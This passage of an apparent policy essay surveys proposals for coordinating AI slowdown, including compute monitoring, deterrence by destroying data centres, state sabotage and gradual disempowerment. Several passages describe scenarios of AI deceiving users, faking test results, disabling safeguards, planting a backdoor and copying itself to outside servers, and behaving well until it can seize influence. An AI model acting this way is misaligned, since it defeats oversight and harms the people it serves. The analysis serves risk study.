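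The plan's security measures might prevent some of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But these measures are meant mainly to stop an AI from escaping, and they would be weaker if the government running the building wanted to take the weights and research results out.

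By the mid-2030s, a cheat could have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but he admits that engineers would need the same kind of help to find and repair the flaws. A reader of Forethought's post argued more optimistically that good enough checks on compute would solve most of these problems, and that nobody knows how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive advantage. That is a fair reply about detection, but it doesn't address whether others could then destroy the compute or would be willing to.

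A country that planned to cheat could prepare for an attack by disabling the shutdown controls in its chips, disrupting its rival's forces or flying in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson would therefore ban each country's military from the area around its own data centres. Adding more countries would complicate the arrangement. If Europe reached the frontier, it might have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breach, and could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

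### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States and Russia from attacking each other, as intended. Under the compute plan, however, governments are supposed to enforce the deal by attacking data centres. If the United States cheats and China destroys American data centres, China can expect to lose its own in return. Fear of that retaliation would discourage China from enforcing the deal, while the United States went on cheating.

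Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon build more. Davidson argues that each side would have to destroy the other's factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Suppose losing its own factories and robots would be 40% as bad for China as a catastrophe. China should then carry out the threat only if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 40 percentage points.

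Enforcement could also leave China further behind. In the plan's version of 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. If both lost everything except what they had in storage, the ratio would be ten to one. Because the United States would gain this larger lead by responding to a Chinese breach, its threat to enforce is more believable than China's. Chinese leaders might suspect that an American president would use a doubtful breach as an excuse to enforce.

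Kokotajlo points out another difference from nuclear weapons that helps the plan. He thinks AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on the country that built them, which a country's own missiles are very unlikely to do. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have as much to fear from an American intelligence explosion as Americans do, and destroying the data centres is self-defence. Their threat to do so is then believable even if carrying it out would be very damaging to China. But leaders in both countries would have to keep believing in the danger for ten years, through several elections and perhaps a long period in which AI caused no disaster. A government that had doubts and spent a few days discussing them might decide too late.

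A breach would also be hard to recognise. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, contrasts it with a nuclear launch, which radar can detect and both sides understand. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. A government could also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy depended less on chips. Friedman adds that nuclear forces deter partly because enough of them would survive a first strike. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy would not survive one, so each side would be tempted to seize or attack the other's first in a crisis.

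Davidson suggests removing the hesitation by letting very reliable AI systems attack the data centres automatically once they detect a breach. This makes the threat believable, but a false alarm would then set off a disastrous attack. In the earlier example of 100 monitored data centres, inspectors got about one false alarm a month. If further checks removed 99% of these, there would still be about a 70% chance of at least one getting through in ten years. An automatic system would need to be much more reliable than that before either government could sensibly accept it.

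In thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says one advantage of the idea is that it would let any of a few governments stop AI for everyone. He prefers this to proposals that let the strongest governments or companies disarm others but not themselves.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

Plan A is a hardware-first slowdown, in which AI improves mainly because developers get more chips while governments hold back better methods. Davidson leans towards a software-first slowdown, in which governments would ban new chip factories and new compute for AI, then let methods improve slowly. Developers would use the permitted methods as they appeared, and the stock of chips that a cheater could seize would not keep growing.

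The AI Futures Project has two main reasons for preferring more chips. First, with enough compute, developers can make large models more capable while keeping their reasoning in ordinary language. Getting the same ability from less compute may require models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Second, more chips are less likely to help secret projects, because a hidden laboratory can obtain a new method through a leak but not a hundred thousand new chips. The AI Futures Project also expects that the duty to publish will discourage companies from looking for new methods.

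Davidson replies that unless governments ban neuralese forever, somebody will eventually have to learn how to make it safe. Developers could learn this with the help of less capable models that people can still understand. He would slow leaks by improving security and by favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or special chips, which a secret project would not have.

He isn't sure his approach is safer overall, but he argues that it is easier to reverse. If governments freeze hardware and later find they need more readable models, they can build more data centres. If they build the data centres first and then find they can't detect cheating fast enough, they have to persuade companies to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. This seems right, and it is the strongest argument for starting with a freeze.

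The main weakness of a software-first slowdown is that nobody knows what the next method will be. The Forethought reader who defended checks on compute worried that someone might discover a system that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Governments would have trouble deciding which research to allow. Plan A also has to solve this problem, because it relies on governments to hold methods back. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague description of a technique that made its AI subtly smarter. In this scenario, companies elsewhere copy the technique while an overworked American regulator is still exchanging letters with its Indian counterpart. The participant doubted that regulating methods could slow progress more than twofold, and trusted governments far more to control chips and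 factories.

A more drastic version of the freeze would destroy most existing AI chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. Its supporters guess that rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, so governments would have time to negotiate another deal if the first failed. Kokotajlo thinks this might be at least as good as Plan A, but he worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would have little influence in a world full of AI, might have a great deal in a world without it. The 10-to-20-year estimate is also uncertain. Another participant cited reports that engineers in China had completed a prototype of the most advanced chipmaking machine in 2025 and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028.

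The AI Futures Project has taken the criticism seriously. The scenarios it would like to see include a version of the plan that limits compute instead of methods, which it says would be easier to enforce. But freezing hardware to remove the overhang would preserve America's current advantage in chips, and so remove one of China's main reasons to sign. Under Plan A, China's share of the world's compute rises from about 8% to 20%, while America's falls from 80% to 35%.

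### Who decides, and who gains

Even if neither government cheated, they would often disagree about what the deal allowed. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

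1a3orn objects that this is hardly a decision procedure. The World Trade Organization has a dispute process meant to limit what a powerful country can get by threats alone. Governments would want something similar before they let a rival destroy much of their economy, and without it each serious disagreement could become a crisis. But a voting rule would be hard to agree on, because two members who disagree can't form a majority and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

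One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They argued that open research and the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly although they distrusted and spied on each other. The comparison makes close cooperation between rivals seem more plausible, but those governments had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and their alliance broke down within a few years of defeating it.

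Friedman's main criticism is that the plan assumes away the hardest negotiation, which is over relative power. China would get time to catch up, access to American methods and a place near the frontier. These benefits might persuade Beijing to sign, but they are the ones Washington would least want to give. Without them, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Both governments could fear superintelligence and still be unable to agree on terms.

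Davidson shares part of this worry. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's compute, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese domination. The blogger thezvi agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but notes that governments have often signed agreements that looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent.

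Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the plan, thinks strong transparency and checks would be useful even if governments carried out only part of the plan. Friedman would begin with narrower duties, concessions that either side could reverse, outside help with disputes and a notice period before anyone could leave. A notice period would be most useful in the early years, when a restarted race would still take months and an honest government might want to leave openly. Once a year's progress takes only days or weeks, a government that intends to race has a strong reason to leave without notice.

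## Where fragmented coordination could lead

Coordination could fail through a sudden race after a long slowdown, but shared limits could also weaken over several years or never cover enough, leaving companies and governments with separate and competing rules. People who study AI risk have described four possible outcomes. Local repairs might contain the harm. Rivals might cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted. Governments might sabotage one another's AI projects. People might slowly lose influence even though everyone obeys the rules. One of these outcomes could also lead to another.

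| Outcome | What must fail | Signs beforehand | What could still change its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddling through | Shared limits, though local repairs still work | Frequent incidents that people contain and learn from | A common rule could make it safer; one irreparable harm would end it |
| Chaos among rivals | Everyone's ability to call a halt in time | Competitors a few months apart; accidents that people treat as normal | Slowing all the rivals together; deciding in advance who can order a stop |
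| Sabotage between states | Talks between governments, then deterrence | National AI projects; fortified data centres; unexplained failures in training | Inspections, a working hotline and a shared way to stop projects |
| Gradual loss of influence | People's economic and political leverage | Tax revenue that no longer comes from workers; services that can't run without AI | Limits on dependence, if people impose them early |

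### Local rules and repairs

In the hopeful scenario, companies fix problems as they appear, so governments don't have to agree on much. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky writes that AI trained by familiar methods would probably, but not certainly, be dangerous by default. Much depends on how accurately people grade an AI's work during training, since careless grading can reward deception. Even companies that never think about extinction have reasons to grade accurately, because a coding agent that fakes its test results, for example, is a poor product.

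Özcan and colleagues describe two versions of such a world. In the ending where progress stalls, cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves with AI, and doctors learn to double-check its advice. No AI designs a new bioweapon. In the ending where criminals get powerful hacking agents, governments respond only after the harm is done. NATO and the European Union build stronger cyber defences, and the US, the EU and China rush through matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Small firms have to pay AI companies for protection. The stalled world is safer mainly because its AI is less dangerous, since its governments don't coordinate any better.

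In another of their scenarios, a partial agreement can hinder safety. An AI agent called Nova secretly leaves itself a way into its developer's systems. It later copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams and theft before investigators stop it. The scare eventually leads Washington and Beijing to restrict the public release of stronger models, though both countries keep developing them in private. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception reliably, and dozens of countries agree to license advanced AI. In the other, safety research lags, partly because the restrictions keep academics and foreign safety institutes from studying the stronger models.

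The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that governments can cope for long with only partial coordination. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it predicts that governments will take more control of private AI companies once their AI matters to the military. MIRI also expects powerful open models to help terrorists, and doubts that defences can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to a more hopeful view of defence, since the company detected and contained the intrusion itself, but it is weak evidence that anyone could contain an engineered pandemic.

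### Rivals who each act reasonably

A catastrophe could also happen without anybody behaving unreasonably. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagines that companies learn to make AI reliable enough to be very useful, but not how to control AI far smarter than people. Their agents regularly deceive users or try to switch off the safeguards that slow them down. Some of these failures lead to financial losses, and others kill people. The companies argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, and they are right about the AI of that time. Each new model seems safe enough to use, and no single failure is bad enough to make a government step in.

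At least three companies are within six months of one another, and each new method soon leaks to the others. It takes between six months and three years to get from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence, which is slow enough for people to keep making important decisions but fast enough to put them under great pressure. Company executives and military officers share control without having settled who is responsible for what, and everyone involved can blame someone else for the race. Several dangers grow at about the same time: a war over AI, a deliberate attack such as an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by one company or one country, and an AI that nobody controls.

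Hobbhahn finds this story unsatisfying because it doesn't show which problem to work on. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five dangers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 41%. Eliminating one danger lowers it only to 34%, while halving the probability of all five lowers it to 23%. Slowing every competitor might have a similar effect, because haste worsens all five. A plan that settled in advance who could order a halt, and on what evidence, would also help with more than one danger.

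Much of the story's beginning had come true by late 2026. AI agents were breaking rules, the leading companies were a few months apart, and no binding law limited their pace. Other parts were less accurate. Hobbhahn expected AI to do eight-hour engineering tasks reliably in 2026, but in October OpenAI's agents succeeded at only about a third of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. He also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run, though only by about six weeks. A realistic beginning doesn't show that the ending is likely. Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and thinks AI development could still go very well.

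### States that sabotage each other

If talks failed, a government might decide that the safest course was to reach superintelligence first. It could merge its leading AI companies into a national project with military security. Rival governments would be in danger whether or not the project kept control of its AI. Losing control would put everyone at risk, and keeping it might allow the government behind the project to dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes that rivals would disable such a project before it could finish, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

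The slowdown in *AI 2040* also relies on threats to destroy data centres, but those threats enforce a treaty, whereas under MAIM they replace one. A government would begin by spying on the project. It could then blackmail insiders into corrupting the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power stations, and then fire missiles at the data centres or threaten a wider war.

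Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that a standoff could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

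They do not expect the standoff to remain stable on its own. Governments would have to make clear which projects would provoke an attack and what kind of attack to expect. They would also need to build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombed one that only served customers. The standoff is meant to give governments time to work out something better, and should not last for decades.

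MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four scenarios and rates the danger in each, including the risk of lock-in, in which a harmful order such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues roughly the present arrangement, and "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM.

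| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of researchers who favour a halt, and nobody has measured the risks. In their view, sabotage could slow AI enough to reduce the danger of losing control, but increase the danger of war. A national project looks worse because the government must do seven things: keep its lead, keep AI away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits, control its own AI, turn its lead into dominance and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about one in five.

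### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat and believes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the relevant decision-makers would already have to believe in MAIM, and that there is always a chance someone hasn't heard of it. Secret sabotage makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a government that thinks it has a software bug learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. It might also blame a rival for a real bug and retaliate.

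MIRI argues that the threat of sabotage works only if a project's security keeps out terrorists but not rival governments. Those governments also have to discover and stop a dangerous project before it gains a decisive advantage. A slow takeoff gives them more time, but better chips and methods will probably make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. MIRI suspects that governments would need to cooperate a lot to see enough of each other's work. If so, sabotage could not replace an agreement for long.

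History is not very encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet shows that such attacks are possible, but Iran repaired the damage and later expanded its programme.

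None of this makes racing safe. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a race also raises the risk of war and gives researchers less time to solve the technical problems. The doubts are mainly a reason not to rely on sabotage when inspections or a joint means of stopping AI projects are possible. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a small step toward that kind of cooperation.

### Losing influence without breaking a rule

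Limiting how capable AI may become does not limit how much people hand over to it. Suppose the US and China agree to cap AI at the level of human experts, and both comply. Employers can still replace their staff with permitted AI that costs less. Officials can let it draft laws, and generals can let it plan operations, to keep up with competitors who work faster by doing so. In *AI 2040*, the joint cap holds, yet few Americans still have jobs.

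Kulveit and co-authors named this outcome "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument that AI takes over work and economic decisions, fills culture with its own products, and helps run a state that is efficient but no longer answers to its citizens. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by thezvi, compares the idea to slow takeoff because the change is gradual only by the standards of the usual stories. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to plot against anyone.

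David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the political part in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had better armies and more productive economies. If AI can do the producing and the fighting, states no longer have that reason to treat people well.

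*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares such a state to countries that live on oil money instead of their citizens' work. It states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed a democracy. A government that no longer needs workers might therefore still look after them, especially if it was already democratic, but the workers would have less power to insist on it.

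In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how people might lose control even if governments meant well. He expects AI to become very good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and less good at the aims behind them, such as less crime. A police force using such AI could reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints. People would notice and choose better measures, which would work for a while. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would have measurable goals of its own. Because people really would be getting richer, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

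He also describes a sudden ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well to get it. They would have less reason to behave well once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also combines slow damage with a sudden collapse, but without AI that seeks influence. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and an American and a Chinese bloc run separate technologies and financial systems. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then a cyberattack causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders attempts to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to organise a common response.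 In this story, the split between the blocs does some harm from the start, but it matters most during the recovery.

### Whether people could take control back

The chance of reversing a gradual loss of control depends on how early people try. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done. The AI workers could also stop anyone who tried to undo the change. A country could act before that point, but acting alone might put it at a serious disadvantage. *What failure looks like* predicts that states that slow down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

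One reader of Hobbhahn's essay imagined how this could happen. A government bans automation to bring back jobs. Foreign competitors, now far more efficient, outbid the country for raw materials. Research companies leave, and rich people spend more of their time and money abroad, so many of the jobs that depended on them don't return. A tax on AI would be a milder first step. *Position* argues that governments must pass one early, while they still have a reason to care what workers want. But if only one country taxed AI, companies could move their AI elsewhere, so a common rule would be useful here too.

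### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In August 2026 he criticised Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing how each harm worsens the next while saying little about how people might stop the process. Workers organise, voters change their minds, and governments respond. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. The people who now expect to lose work are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

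He also expects AI to spread differently under different governments. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften job losses, for example, while China's government could control both the technology and the public debate about it. A single worldwide slide into powerlessness is therefore less likely than the stories suggest. Diverging laws could help, because a country that kept people in charge would show others that it was possible.

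Jedlička suggests that society could change abruptly before AI does. In what he calls a "social singularity", people act so strongly on the expectation of superintelligence that they redirect its development. Something similar may have begun on a small scale. The employees who called for pacing in July 2026 and the companies that later proposed limits were responding partly to AI that did not exist yet.

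The criticism applies to some of the stories more than others. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be badly directed and that competition will put countries that slow down at a disadvantage. Kulveit and his co-authors assume that an AI-enhanced security force could prevent a revolution. Jedlička shows that protest is likely, but he has less evidence that it would succeed, and he admits that the machine-breakers' effect was usually short-lived. Resistance could also make things worse. If supporters and opponents of AI came to see each other as enemies, their conflict could produce the kind of crisis Hobbhahn fears.

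A related objection is that institutions have adapted to disruptive technology before. Civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and societies survived industrialisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local problem that soon became global. The example supports her point about speed, but most economies recovered within a few years. Duvenaud's argument is a stronger reply. Workers won votes and social insurance while employers and armies still needed them, so their success does not show what people could win once nobody needed their labour. Jedlička accepts part of this, warning that societies that escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky.

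### How much is evidence

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly, even though it can make the story feel more likely. Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. But many different sequences of events could lead to a similar result, so the low probability of one story does not mean the general danger is small.

Some of these steps have already happened. AI agents have broken into computers, the leading companies are close rivals, and governments have sabotaged one another's industrial sites. Other steps have been argued for but not observed. MIRI says researchers still need to study the history of sabotage between countries and whether leaders would carry out threats of sabotage. No government has yet stopped needing its workers, so the central claim about gradual disempowerment rests on reasoning about incentives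 and on imperfect comparisons with oil states. Jedlička's historical cases have a similar weakness, because none of the machines in them could replace nearly all human labour. He offers the cases as a way to think about AI, not as proof of what will happen.

The stories lead to different expectations. If muddling through works, each serious incident should lead to changes that make the next one less likely. In Hobbhahn's story, incidents pile up while companies keep going much as before. The months after the Hugging Face break-in fit neither story perfectly. OpenAI extended its monitoring and let outsiders investigate, but no binding limit on pace followed. A contest of sabotage would be harder to recognise from outside because both sides would hide what they were doing.

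Governments could test for a gradual loss of influence more directly by tracking how much of their revenue still comes from workers, or by switching off the AI in a public office for a day to see whether the staff can do the job. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for small harms that add up, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She doesn't say which signs would give enough warning, but proposes simulations to help find them.

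Fewer incidents could mean that repairs are working, but the count doesn't show whether people are ready for a more serious failure. Christiano warns that if people become good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to prepare for something worse.
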